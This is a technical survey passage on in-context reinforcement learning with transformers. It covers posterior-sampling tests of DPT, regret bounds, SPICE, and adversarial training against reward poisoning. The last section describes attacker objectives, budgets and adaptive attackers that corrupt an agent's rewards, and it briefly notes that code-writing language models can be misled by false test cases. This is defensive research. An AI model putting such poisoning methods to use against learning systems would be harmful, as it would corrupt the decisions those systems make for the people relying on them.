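The success on unseen goals doesn't follow from the theorem. A perfect posterior sampler with a prior over the 80 training goals would assign the other 20 zero probability and never try to reach them. The trained network must have generalised from neighbouring cells, which is useful but departs from exact posterior sampling.

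### Does a trained DPT sample from the posterior?

Similar regret doesn't prove that DPT and Thompson sampling choose actions in the same way. Polubarov and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in Vintix II, their 928-million-parameter DPT. They sampled 100 actions for the same observation and found that the actions became less spread out as the context grew from zero to 500 steps. Posterior sampling would produce this pattern, but so would any model that becomes more confident with more data.

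Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, derived two stricter tests. The first relies on the fact that, in these bandits, an exact posterior depends only on how often the agent pulled each arm and on each arm's total reward. They sorted the pulls by reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with different ones that had the same sum. A posterior sampler's action probabilities would stay the same, but DPT's changed systematically in every test, on bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits.

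The second test is whether the agent's current belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. In the example above, the agent believes that A is best with probability 0.7. One pull of B moves this belief to 0 with probability 0.3 and to 1 with probability 0.7, so the average is still 0.7.

DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that do and used them to simulate how a record would continue. Both variants failed almost every test. One of them, DPT′, predicts the reward of the best arm, so its simulated results are too favourable and its failure is hard to interpret. In the same example, even a perfectly trained DPT′ would raise its average belief in B from 0.3 to 0.51. The other variant, GDPT, learns to predict the next pull and reward in Thompson sampling's records, which makes the test fairer. On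 bandits with normally distributed rewards, its regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, but it still failed.

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so an exact match was never likely. With 5,000 samples per test, even small deviations are statistically significant, and the significance levels don't measure their size. Chen and colleagues also tried a DPT designed to ignore the order of its context. It automatically passed the sorting test but failed when they replaced the rewards, so sensitivity to order can't fully explain the mismatch. Posterior sampling still explains well why DPT explores, but a particular trained model may act differently.

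### Heuristic Transformer

DPT has to work out its uncertainty about the task from the raw record. Dippel, Lisitsa and Peng (2025), in *Heuristic Transformer*, supply a summary of this uncertainty as an extra input. Training has two phases. In the first, an inference network reads the interactions and outputs a probability distribution q over a short list of numbers m, which describes the task's rewards. A second network tries to reconstruct the rewards from m. Together they maximise

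E_q[ log p(rewards | m) ] − KL( q_t ‖ q_(t−1) )

The first term is high if m contains enough information to reconstruct the rewards. The second term measures how far the belief q_t has moved from the previous belief, so the belief changes only when the change improves the reconstruction. In the second phase, a transformer learns to predict the optimal action from the record and the query state, as in DPT, but it also takes the belief as input.

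The belief can make training easier, because the transformer no longer has to learn by itself which parts of the record matter for the reward. A perfect DPT would gain nothing from the belief, because the network computes it from the same record and so adds no new information.

In Dark Room, the Heuristic Transformer collected more reward than DPT, especially in the early episodes. The difference was larger in a version with 16 times the complexity but only four times the context. The Heuristic Transformer improved steadily there, while DPT made little progress and often failed to find the goal.

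Dippel and colleagues also made movement unreliable. With a fixed probability, an agent that tried to move up went left or right instead, and likewise for other directions. At a probability of 20%, the Heuristic Transformer did almost as well as in the ordinary room. At 40%, its returns fell further but remained above DPT's. The belief covers only rewards, so it can't have represented the slipping. A likely explanation is that the belief helps the agent remember where the goal is, and the agent can correct a slip at the next step because it sees its position.

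Some of the Heuristic Transformer's advantage over DPT probably has a cause other than its belief about the reward. It scored 5% to 15% higher than DPT on four simulated walking and swimming problems, but each problem was a single fixed task, with no uncertainty about the reward for a belief to capture. On five-armed bandits, the Heuristic Transformer's regret was comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling and slightly lower than DPT's.

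### Training without optimal-action labels

Both DPT and the Heuristic Transformer need the optimal action for each training example. These labels are easy to compute for a simulated bandit or room, but for a harder problem, developers would first have to solve every training task. Lee and colleagues tested a substitute in Dark Room by training a separate agent on each of the 80 tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used each agent's actions as labels and its recorded interactions as contexts. With these labels, DPT did about as well as it did with optimal labels, and better than AD trained on the same data.

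Other methods avoid these labels. *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning* (2024) trains a transformer to predict each arm's reward, which it can learn from ordinary records. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) reports results competitive with DPT's on navigation tasks.

In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, the transformer learns the value of each action given the whole record, using targets like those of DQN, and at test time it takes the action with the highest value. The targets count later rewards in the same task, so an action can have a high value because of what it reveals, as it can when a model is trained on reward over a block. With random training data, this method did much better than a transformer that imitated the recorded actions. That comparison doesn't show whether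 it would also beat DPT, which has better labels. The method still needs data that covers the relevant situations, and its guarantee weakens as coverage gets worse.

Language models can also learn from optimal actions. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 80 Dark Room goals. On the other 20, it collected about 87 rewards per episode, or 95% of what an agent that knew the goal would collect. But its context included example runs by such an agent, so this tested whether the model could read the goal's location from those runs rather than find it by exploring.

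### When the learned prior misleads

DPT learns its prior from the training tasks, which helps only if the test tasks are similar. Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4, and the left arm was better in 95% of training tasks. If the right arm is better in the test task, a perfect DPT needs about 15 pulls before it assigns the two arms equal probability of being better. If the left arm was better in 99.9% of training tasks, it needs about 36. The delay is modest because each pull changes the odds by a similar factor.

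If the right arm was never better in training but is better in the new task, no amount of evidence can change the prediction, and regret grows linearly. The agent may pull the left arm a thousand times and get a reward only 40% of the time, but in every task it trained on, the right arm was worse. A real network may generalise beyond its prior, as DPT did with the unseen goals, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

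Trained models may also explore less than posterior sampling would. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) found that its transformer beat standard bandit algorithms over 100 steps. The paper attributes this to the transformer's knowledge of the training distribution and to its greedier choices, which help mainly over short horizons.

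*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) describes a related risk in DPT. The model learns only from a fixed dataset, and if it commits early to a misleading arm, its interaction history may soon look unlike anything in that dataset. The paper proposes adding a term that encourages exploration to the training objective. A later section describes a different method, which trains DPT against an adversary that corrupts the rewards to prepare it for deliberately misleading histories.

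## What has been proved about the regret of in-context learners

The posterior-sampling theorem for DPT assumes a model that predicts perfectly. For a real transformer, researchers must show that some setting of its weights computes a good exploration algorithm, that training finds such a setting, and that the trained agent's regret stays low on new tasks. They have largely settled whether suitable weights exist for several standard algorithms. They know less about training, and most of their guarantees for new tasks apply only when those tasks come from the training distribution.

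### What supervised pretraining converges to

In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei treat AD and DPT as two cases of one method. A context algorithm plays the training tasks and produces the records, and an expert labels each step with an action. The expert may know things that the model can't see, such as the payout rates, so the model can't always copy it exactly. With enough data, the model learns the expert's average choice over everything that fits the record so far:

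π̄(a | h_t, o_t) = E[ expert's probability of a | h_t, o_t ]

This average is the target algorithm. For AD, the target is the source algorithm, and for DPT, it is Thompson sampling.

The main theorem limits the difference between the expected total reward of the trained agent and that of the target, if rewards lie between −1 and 1:

difference ≤ c · T² · √ρ · ( √(log(N·T/δ) / n) + √ε )

- T is the number of steps. It appears squared because errors add up over T steps, and one wrong action can affect the reward of the whole run.
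- n is the number of training records, each from a freshly drawn task.
- N measures the variety of the networks that training can choose from. It is the number of networks needed so that every other one behaves almost like one of them.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky training set.
- ε measures how far the best available network is from the target. It is 0 if some network computes the target exactly.
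- ρ measures the mismatch between the context algorithm and the target.
- c is a fixed constant.

The theorem assumes that training finds the network that best fits the data. It therefore covers how much data is enough, but not whether gradient descent reaches that network.

### The mismatch between the data and the target

The distribution ratio ρ compares how likely the two algorithms are to take the same actions:

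ρ = E[ Π_t π̄(a_t | h_t, o_t) / π_0(a_t | h_t, o_t) ]

Here π_0 is the context algorithm, and the expectation is over records that the target algorithm would produce. In AD the context and target algorithms are the same, so ρ is 1. The guarantee is then limited by the source algorithm, and if that algorithm explores badly, more data will not help.

In DPT, ρ can be enormous. Suppose the context algorithm picks among five arms at random, while the target has settled on one of them. Each further pull multiplies the ratio by 5, so 20 pulls multiply it by about 95 trillion and its square root by about 10 million. The training data contain almost no records like those the agent will produce once it has settled on an arm, so they hardly constrain what it does after that.

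Developers can limit ρ by adding records from the target algorithm to the data. If these records make up half of the data, no record is more than twice as likely under the target algorithm as in the data, so ρ is at most 2. If they make up a share α of the data, ρ is at most 1/α.

Lin, Bai and Mei trained models to imitate Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits with 200 pulls. Thompson sampling generated 0%, 10%, 50% or all of the training records, and random play generated the rest. Regret was higher when more of the records came from random play. But even the model trained only on random play imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 pulls, which is better than the theory predicts. The original DPT also did well without any Thompson sampling records, perhaps because some of its random records consisted mostly of pulls of one arm and so resembled those of an agent that has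 settled on an arm.

### How attention layers carry out standard algorithms

To show that ε can be small, Lin, Bai and Mei constructed suitable weights by hand. Their first construction is for LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear bandits. LinUCB estimates the weights w of the features by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ_j (r_j − w·x_j)² + λ|w|²

where x_j holds the features of the arm pulled at step j, r_j is its reward, and λ keeps the estimate from becoming too large. Gradient descent solves this by repeatedly adding a multiple of Σ_j (r_j − w·x_j) x_j − λw to the current estimate.

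An attention layer can perform such a step because it computes a weighted sum over all earlier entries. For pull j, the weight is the prediction error and the vector being summed is x_j. Suppose one pull with features (1, 0) gave a reward of 0.7 and another with features (0, 1) gave 0.4. With λ = 0 and a step size of 0.5, each layer halves the error, so the estimate goes from (0, 0) to (0.35, 0.2) after one layer and (0.525, 0.3) after two.

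Convergence is slower if the record covers some combinations of features much better than others. Plain gradient descent may then need a number of layers proportional to T. Lin, Bai and Mei use accelerated gradient descent, which carries momentum from one step to the next and needs only about √T layers. For 200 pulls, that is about 14 layers instead of 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Computing LinUCB's margin of error requires solving similar linear equations. The network then turns the scores into probabilities that strongly favour the action with the highest score.

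Thompson sampling draws w from a normal distribution that is wider in directions where the data are sparse. Producing these draws requires the square root of a matrix. Lin, Bai and Mei show that attention layers can approximate this square root with ratios of polynomials. The construction again needs about √T layers.

UCB-VI extends UCB to problems with several steps per episode. It uses counts of past transitions to estimate where each action leads, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plans backwards from the end of the episode. With S states, A actions and H steps, a transformer with 2H + 8 layers can reproduce a slightly softened version exactly. The 10 × 10 Dark Room with 100 steps would require 208 layers. It would also require on the order of HS²A attention heads, or about 5 million, where each head is a unit within a layer that computes its own weighted sum. The networks that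 solve Dark Room in experiments are far smaller, so they must use a method that needs fewer layers and heads.

### When the regret bounds become vacuous

Adding the imitation error to LinUCB's own regret gives a bound for a transformer trained on LinUCB's records. With d features, its average regret over the training distribution is at most of order

d√T · log T + T² · √(log(N·T/δ) / n)

For networks large enough for the construction, log N can be of order T^3.5 · d² · A³, ignoring logarithmic factors. This expression is about 2.8 trillion for the simulations in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, which used 5 features (d), 10 arms (A) and 200 pulls (T). Getting the second term below T, the order of regret that even a useless agent has, would then require about 10^17 training records.

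Lin, Bai and Mei trained an eight-layer transformer on 100,000 records, and it nearly matched LinUCB and had lower regret than Thompson sampling. On five-armed bandits with payouts of 0 or 1, a transformer trained on UCB's records had the same regret curve as UCB. A DPT model matched its target, Thompson sampling, on these bandits and so had higher regret than UCB. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which factors increase the error than for predicting its size.

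The bound also doesn't show that any one trained network has sublinear regret indefinitely. For a fixed number of records n, the second term grows faster than the number of pulls T. Keeping that term at the order of √T requires n to grow as T^6.5, so doubling the number of pulls takes about 90 times as many records. The constructed network also has to get deeper as T grows.

For UCB-VI, the regret bound is too large to be useful even if the imitation is perfect. It contains a term of order H³S²A, which is 50 billion in the 10 × 10 Dark Room. Regret there cannot exceed 100 per episode, so the bound is above the largest possible regret for the first 500 million episodes.

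### A linear-attention block that learns SARSA

Whether gradient descent finds the constructed weights is easier to study in a smaller network. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, analyse a single attention layer with one head and linear attention, which leaves out the usual nonlinear step. The layer carries out SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of taking action a in state s as w·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features. After n steps, SARSA updates w by

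w ← w + (α/n) Σ_i δ_i φ_i, with δ_i = r_(i+1) + γ w·φ_(i+1) − w·φ_i

Here α is a step size and γ the discount. The error δ_i is the reward plus the discounted value of the next step, minus the predicted value of the current step. If the current value is 0.3, the next value 0.5, the reward 0.2 and γ 0.5, the error is 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.15, so w moves towards predicting a higher value for the current step.

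The network's input has one column per step, containing φ_i, γφ_(i+1) and r_(i+1), and a final column containing 1 and the current w. The layer computes

H + (1/n) (VH)(HᵀPH)

where H is the input and P and V are the weights. With the constructed P, multiplying a step's column by the final column gives exactly δ_i. The constructed V turns the same step's column into αφ_i. The layer then adds up the products and outputs the new w.

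A similar construction covers actor-critic, which updates a policy together with a value estimate. It needs more information in the input, which must already contain the direction in which each action would change the policy. When Liang and Lai supplied raw features instead, the network no longer learned the exact update.

Liang and Lai then trained the layer to reproduce SARSA's updates and proved that training converges exponentially fast to the constructed weights. The proof assumes sufficiently varied training tasks, a starting point close to a solution, and continuous training rather than separate steps based on random samples. They say this is the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

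In the experiments, the weights that the construction uses started at small random values, and the blocks it doesn't need started at zero. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the relevant weights matched the construction with a cosine similarity of 1.000, where 1 means the same up to scale. On 100 new tasks, the layer's returns closely followed those of SARSA. The layer also matched SARSA on a cliff-walking task unlike those in training, and found the shortest safe path. With nonlinear ReLU attention, matching the algorithm took two heads, probably because ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so one head can't represent both positive and negative errors.

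This result concerns learning from experience rather than deciding how to explore. The layer outputs a new w, and an ordinary program uses it to choose actions with epsilon-greedy, acting at random 10% of the time. The program also carries w from one window of 20 steps to the next. Liang and Lai give no regret bound, and because the share of random actions is constant, regret would grow linearly even if the layer learned SARSA perfectly.

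### SPICE: a learned prior with a UCB rule

SPICE, introduced in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), also leaves exploration to a hand-written rule, but this rule has a regret guarantee. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* explains that standard training on records of poor play amounts to imitating that play. To address this problem, SPICE trains a transformer with several output heads that each estimate the value of every action from rewards. The average of the heads' estimates serves as a prior estimate, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

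On a bandit, SPICE combines the prior with the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest score:

score = (N₀μ₀ + nμ̂) / (N₀ + n) + σ √(2 ln t / (N₀ + n))

Here μ₀ is the prior estimate, μ̂ the average reward from the arm's n actual pulls, σ the noise level and t the current step. The prior counts as N₀ imaginary pulls, and N₀ is larger when the heads agree. Suppose the prior estimate for an arm is 0.9 with N₀ = 10, but the arm's true mean reward is 0.4. After 40 pulls averaging 0.4, the combined estimate has fallen to 0.5.

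Berkes and colleagues state that the expected regret over T pulls is at most

Σ_a ( 32σ² ln T / Δ_a² + 4N₀|μ₀ − μ_a| ) + O(1)

where the sum runs over all arms except the best, μ_a is arm a's true mean, Δ_a is its gap to the best arm, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. The first term is logarithmic, as in ordinary UCB. The second is the one-off cost of a wrong prior, which is 4 × 10 × 0.5 = 20 for the arm above.

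However, the second term leaves out the prior for the best arm, where an error can add much more regret. Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.7 and arm B has a mean reward of 0.4, with σ = 0.5. The prior is right about B but estimates A at 0 with N₀ = 100. If SPICE hasn't pulled A after a million steps, A's score is 0.5 × √(2 ln 1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 0.26, while B's is about 0.4. SPICE would not try A until about step 79 trillion. After a million steps its regret is about 300,000, while the bound's explicit terms add up to 1,228. The bound can hold only if the O(1) term includes the difference, so the constant regret from a bad prior may be enormous.

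A second theorem covers problems with several steps per episode and gives regret of order H√(SAK) over K episodes, plus a constant for errors in the prior. It requires a larger exploration bonus when the prior is more confident, which should prevent the failure above. But it assumes that the value estimates SPICE computes from its experience are correct on average. In Dark Room, an agent may take a good first step and then wander without finding the goal. Its rewards are then far below what that step was worth, so the assumption is least plausible while the agent is still exploring.

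Berkes and colleagues trained SPICE on deliberately poor data. On five-armed bandits with 500 pulls, its regret was close to UCB's. In the 10 × 10 Dark Room with unseen goals, its regret levelled off after a short search, while DPT collected almost no reward. DPT had little chance of doing well, because its training labels were random arms in the bandits and the last action of a random agent in Dark Room. The comparison shows that SPICE can work without good labels, but not that it beats a properly trained DPT.

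SPICE's guarantee comes from the UCB rule, and the transformer affects it only through the prior. With a completely uncertain prior, SPICE becomes ordinary UCB and needs no transformer. The guarantee also assumes that the task stays the same. Run and Ding point out that a value estimate based on outdated context can still lead to bad actions.

### Do trained networks use the constructed algorithms?

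Liang and Lai could answer this by comparing weights, and found a close match, but their network had a single linear layer and they trained it directly on SARSA's updates. AD and DPT learn from actions, and their training doesn't require any particular internal calculation.

The test in which Chen and colleagues sorted the record by reward gives indirect evidence about DPT. The LinUCB and Thompson sampling constructions depend on sums over the record, which sorting doesn't change, so a network running either one would pass. The DPT models failed, so they weren't running the constructed Thompson sampling exactly. An unusual learned prior can't explain the failure, because the test allows for any prior. GDPT, which learns from Thompson sampling's own records and so has ρ = 1, also failed.

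The theorems about training bound the average error on records that the target algorithm would produce, so these failures don't contradict them. Records sorted by reward almost never occur in normal play. The constructed LinUCB network approximates LinUCB on every possible record up to its horizon, but training pushes a network to do so only on records like those in its data. In early experiments, Lin, Bai and Mei noticed that their trained transformers did poorly when the reward distribution changed or the run was longer than in training.

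For example, a network might imitate LinUCB perfectly for 200 pulls and then choose the first arm forever. If every training record ends at pull 200, this network has the same training loss as one that continues with LinUCB, and the same regret guarantee for T = 200. From pull 201, its regret grows linearly on every task where the first arm isn't the best.

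## Adversarial training against corrupted rewards

False rewards can mislead an agent that learns in context. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an attacker can change an agent's behaviour through its rewards only during training, because the finished policy no longer uses them. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) still takes rewards as input after its weights are frozen. Tampering with these rewards is a form of reward poisoning.

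Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained DPT together with programs that corrupt its rewards. The resulting model, AT-DPT, performs well under attacks that badly mislead standard bandit algorithms. It performs less well when the corruption differs from the corruption used in training.

### How little it takes to mislead a bandit algorithm

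Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.7 and arm B gives 0.4, and an attacker wants the agent to pull B. If the attacker subtracts slightly more than 0.3 from every reward of A, B looks better, and a good algorithm soon settles on B. After that, the attacker only has to act when the agent tries A again, which is rare. Raising B's rewards would work too, but the attacker would have to alter the reward on almost every pull.

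In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker who alters the rewards can steer epsilon-greedy and UCB toward a worse arm without knowing the arms' means. The total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls. For two arms with a noise level of 0.3 and a safety margin of 0.3, their bound implies that UCB very probably pulls the worse arm in all but about 126 of a million rounds.

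Language models that write code have a similar weakness. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested were sensitive to incorrect test cases in their context, and that training on such cases only partly solved the problem.

One defence assumes that most rewards are genuine. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Niss and Tewari (2019) let an attacker alter at most a fraction ε of each arm's rewards, by any amount. Their motivation was education, where bandit algorithms may rely on ratings from careless participants. Their robust version of UCB replaces each arm's average with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest rewards. If eight of ten rewards are 0.7 and an attacker changes the other two to −5, the ordinary average is −0.44. Removing the two highest and two lowest rewards brings it back to 0.7. Smaller false rewards may survive the trimming, but they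 distort the average less.

Thompson sampling is harder to protect, because an agent that sees altered rewards can't compute the true posterior. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, replace the posterior with "pseudo-posteriors" that are harder to manipulate.

### The contamination model and the two objectives

Sasnauskas and colleagues let an attacker alter each reward with probability ε:

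observed reward = the attacker's reward with probability ε, and the true reward otherwise

The attacker sees the agent's action and the true reward, but the agent sees only the reward it receives and doesn't know whether the attacker has altered it. In the main bandit experiments, the attacker adds a fixed amount φ(i) whenever it alters a reward from arm i. An arm with a true mean of μ_i therefore appears to have a mean of μ_i + εφ(i).

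While ε determines how often the attacker acts, a budget B limits how large its changes can be. It applies to all arms together, through the length of the list of changes:

‖φ‖ = √( Σ_i φ(i)² )

In the main experiments B is 3, so the attacker can subtract 3 from one arm's rewards, or about 1.34 from each of five arms. With ε = 0.4, subtracting 3 from the best arm's rewards lowers its apparent mean by 1.2. Since all true means lie between 0 and 1, this makes the best arm look like the worst.

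The agent and the attacker have opposing objectives:

agent: maximise E[ Σ_t r_t ]

attacker: maximise −E[ Σ_t r_t ] − λ max(0, ‖φ‖ − B)

Here r_t is the true reward at step t, and λ is 10. The budget is soft, so the attacker may exceed it but receives a penalty. Exceeding it by 0.1 brings a penalty of 1 point, which is worthwhile if it lowers the agent's total true reward by more than 1 point. A similar penalty limits the variance of randomized attacks.

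Regret also uses true rewards. Niss and Tewari point out that comparing the best arm's true rewards with the agent's altered ones would show little about the agent's choices, and the result could even be negative.

Sasnauskas and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor any attacker could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

### Training the agent and its attackers together

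Training starts with an ordinary DPT, pretrained on clean rewards. For bandits, Sasnauskas and colleagues then run 20 rounds of adversarial training on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. A round has three steps:

1. The agent makes 500 pulls in every task, adding each observed reward to its context as it goes.
2. Each attacker learns from the true rewards of these pulls, using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to lower the agent's future reward.
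3. The agent learns to predict the best arm in each task from its corrupted records.

The labels in step 3 are always correct because they come from the true payout rates. The agent therefore sees many examples of what a good arm looks like when attackers tamper with its rewards. In the next round, the attackers look for new weaknesses in the improved agent. They alter only the rewards the agent observes, while the adversaries in the next section design whole environments.

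The agent's regret rose sharply in the early rounds, then fell as the agent learned to recover. Adversarial training took about 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.4 hours for pretraining. For the final tests, Sasnauskas and colleagues used attackers from a different AT-DPT training run, so the tested model had not been trained against them.

### Regret on five-armed bandits

The test bandits come from the same distribution as in the original DPT experiments. An agent choosing arms at random would have a regret of about 167 over 500 pulls. The table gives regret with ε = 0.4. In the random condition, each arm's change is a random draw within the same budget.

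| Algorithm | Attackers trained against AT-DPT | Attackers trained against this algorithm | Random corruption | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Robust UCB | 86.0 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 102.9 | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 104.1 | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

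Against attackers trained to target AT-DPT, AT-DPT had less than 40% of the regret of the model without adversarial training and less than a quarter of Thompson sampling's. The differences were about as large when each of the other algorithms faced attackers trained to target it.

The robust algorithms did poorly even though Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned them. Robust UCB probably did poorly mainly because of the amount of corruption. With ε = 0.4, trimming discards 80% of the rewards. Niss and Tewari's guarantee also requires a small ε. In these bandits, Niss and Tewari's margin of error for the trimmed mean would be more than 14 by the end of the run, while the arms' means differ by at most 1.

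AT-DPT's robustness came with slightly higher regret on clean rewards, 13.0 against 11.5 for DPT. Its regret under random corruption is more concerning. At 38.7, it was slightly higher than DPT's and clearly higher than robust UCB's 31.8. Adversarial training protected the model against attackers trying to mislead it, but not against changes that didn't depend on which arm was best.

AT-DPT also depends on accurate labels. When 30% of them named the second-best arm, its regret rose to 41.2 under attack and 25.9 on clean rewards.

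### Posterior sampling with a corrected posterior

Sasnauskas and colleagues interpret AT-DPT as posterior sampling with a "corrected" posterior. A perfect DPT chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the record. If the DPT was trained on corrupted records, these probabilities account for how attackers alter rewards.

For example, suppose an arm's mean reward is either 0.8 or 0.2, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the agent observes a reward of −2.2. This is extremely unlikely under either mean, but even less likely under 0.8, which is further away. An agent that treats the reward as genuine will multiply its odds in favour of 0.2 by about 66 million, so one false reward can outweigh many genuine ones.

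Now suppose the agent has learned that attackers subtract 3 from 40% of good arms' rewards and leave bad arms' rewards unchanged. A reward of −2.2 is typical of an altered reward from the better arm, and the worse arm would almost never produce it, so the same observation is now overwhelming evidence that the arm is good.

A model that has learned such a pattern can benefit from being attacked. This may have happened in linear bandits like those of the original DPT experiments. With ε = 0.4, AT-DPT's regret was 2.5 under the attackers trained against it, compared with 37.7 for LinUCB, 37.5 for a robust version of LinUCB and 70.3 for DPT. On clean rewards, all four had regrets between 2.9 and 3.9, and AT-DPT's was the highest. With ε = 0.2, AT-DPT's regret was 1.4 under attack and 3.9 without it, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. The most likely explanation is that the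 attack revealed which arms were good.

The structure of linear bandits also makes tampering easier to detect. If an arm with features (1, 0) has a mean reward of 0.3 and an arm with features (0, 1) has a mean of 0.5, an arm with features (1, 1) must have a mean of 0.8, so an apparent mean of −0.4 would be inconsistent with the other two. Sasnauskas and colleagues likewise attribute part of the advantage to the model's prior knowledge of the tasks, which makes implausible corruption ineffective.

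Random corruption lowers the rewards of bad arms as often as those of good ones. A model that treats suspiciously low rewards as a sign of a good arm would make mistakes, which may be why AT-DPT did relatively badly in that condition.

### Attackers that adapt during the run

The attackers described so far add the same amount to an arm's rewards throughout a run. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which are transformers that read the agent's past actions and true rewards before choosing each false reward. Such an attacker could, for example, wait until the agent relies on an arm before lowering that arm's rewards.

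The next table again uses ε = 0.4 and attackers trained against AT-DPT. These attackers trained for 400 rounds, so the figures for fixed attacks differ slightly from those above.

| Algorithm | Adaptive attackers | Fixed attackers | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained on fixed attacks | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT trained on adaptive attacks | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| DPT | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
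| Robust UCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 9.1 |

The model trained on fixed attacks lost almost all the benefit of that training against adaptive attackers. Its regret was 88.1, about the same as robust UCB and Thompson sampling. Those two hand-written algorithms did no worse against adaptive attackers than against fixed ones, which suggests that the only defence the model had learned was to recognise fixed changes.

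Training on adaptive attacks reduced regret to 37.1, and the model did about equally well against fixed attacks. Its regret on clean rewards rose to 21.3, but the size of this increase is uncertain because the runs varied so much. A developer who expects only fixed attacks would do better to train on those.

Adaptive attackers can also do much more damage with few false rewards. With ε = 0.1, they raised Thompson sampling's regret to 102.8, while fixed attackers raised it only to 27.8. An adaptive attacker may be able to concentrate on whichever arm the agent currently prefers, whereas a fixed one has to divide its budget among the arms in advance.

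### Two-goal Dark Room and Miniworld

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested whether the method works when the agent has to navigate, using a 5 × 5 version of Dark Room with two hidden goals. One goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 2, and an episode lasts 200 steps. An agent that knew the location of the better goal could collect at least 386. Attackers can change a reward by −1, 0 or 1, with a budget of 10 across the whole grid.

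Two of the comparison methods, natural policy gradient and Q-learning, are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms that learn each task from scratch. They trained for 100 episodes before the evaluation. The table gives reward per episode with ε = 0.4.

| Algorithm | Attackers trained against AT-DPT | Attackers trained against DPT | Random corruption | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 242.2 | 267.5 | 258.2 | 267.4 |
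| DPT | 216.1 | 143.5 | 266.2 | 306.8 |
| Natural policy gradient | 237.2 | 243.7 | 235.3 | 241.7 |
| Q-learning | 198.1 | 238.6 | 229.0 | 225.6 |

Adversarial training helped most against the attackers trained to exploit DPT, raising reward from 143.5 to 267.5. When rewards were clean, it reduced reward by about 13%, a larger loss than the bandit results would suggest. AT-DPT's lead over natural policy gradient under its own attackers is within the margin of error, but AT-DPT did this without the 100 practice episodes.

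In one training run, an attacker harmed the agent by raising the observed reward of the better goal from 2 to 3. The agent ended up staying in a cell with a low reward. A higher reward is no reason to avoid a goal, so the attack exploited the network's unfamiliarity with a reward of 3, which had never occurred in pretraining. After the next round of training, the agent ignored the same attack.

Miniworld is a 3D environment in which the agent navigates from images and must find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. Under attackers trained against AT-DPT, with ε = 0.4, AT-DPT collected 104.8 per episode, compared with 81.2 for DPT and 83.5 for PPO after 100 episodes of practice. On clean rewards, AT-DPT and DPT were about equal, at 112.7 and 110.0, while PPO collected 123.5. The margins of error are wide, but under attackers trained against DPT, AT-DPT had a larger advantage over DPT,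 collecting 116.8 against DPT's 70.2.

### The missing guarantee

If AT-DPT were a perfect predictor, DPT's posterior-sampling theorem would suggest that it samples from the corrected posterior for the attackers it trained with. If training had also reached an equilibrium, no other attack within the budget should do more damage than these attackers. Sasnauskas and colleagues make this argument but don't prove that training comes close to an equilibrium, or that being close to one is good enough.

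The results under random corruption suggest that the bandit training did not reach an equilibrium. At equilibrium, a trained attacker would do at least as much harm as a random one, but random corruption caused a regret of 38.7 and the trained attackers, with the same budget, caused only 24.2. The difference may be partly because the test attackers had trained against another copy of the model. However, the gap was even larger when Sasnauskas and colleagues trained AT-DPT with a budget of 1 and tested it with a budget of 5. Its regret was then 34.9 under the trained attackers and 69.8 under random corruption.

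The argument also requires that the corrupted rewards still contain enough information to identify the true means, which they may not. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.4, and an attacker can replace 40% of rewards with values it chooses. It can move A's apparent reward rate anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82, and B's anywhere from 0.24 to 0.64. If it sets both to 0.5, the observed rewards contain no information about which arm is better, and regret must grow linearly for any learner. The fixed attacks on normally distributed rewards are easier to detect, because adding the same amount to some of an arm's rewards creates a recognisable second cluster.

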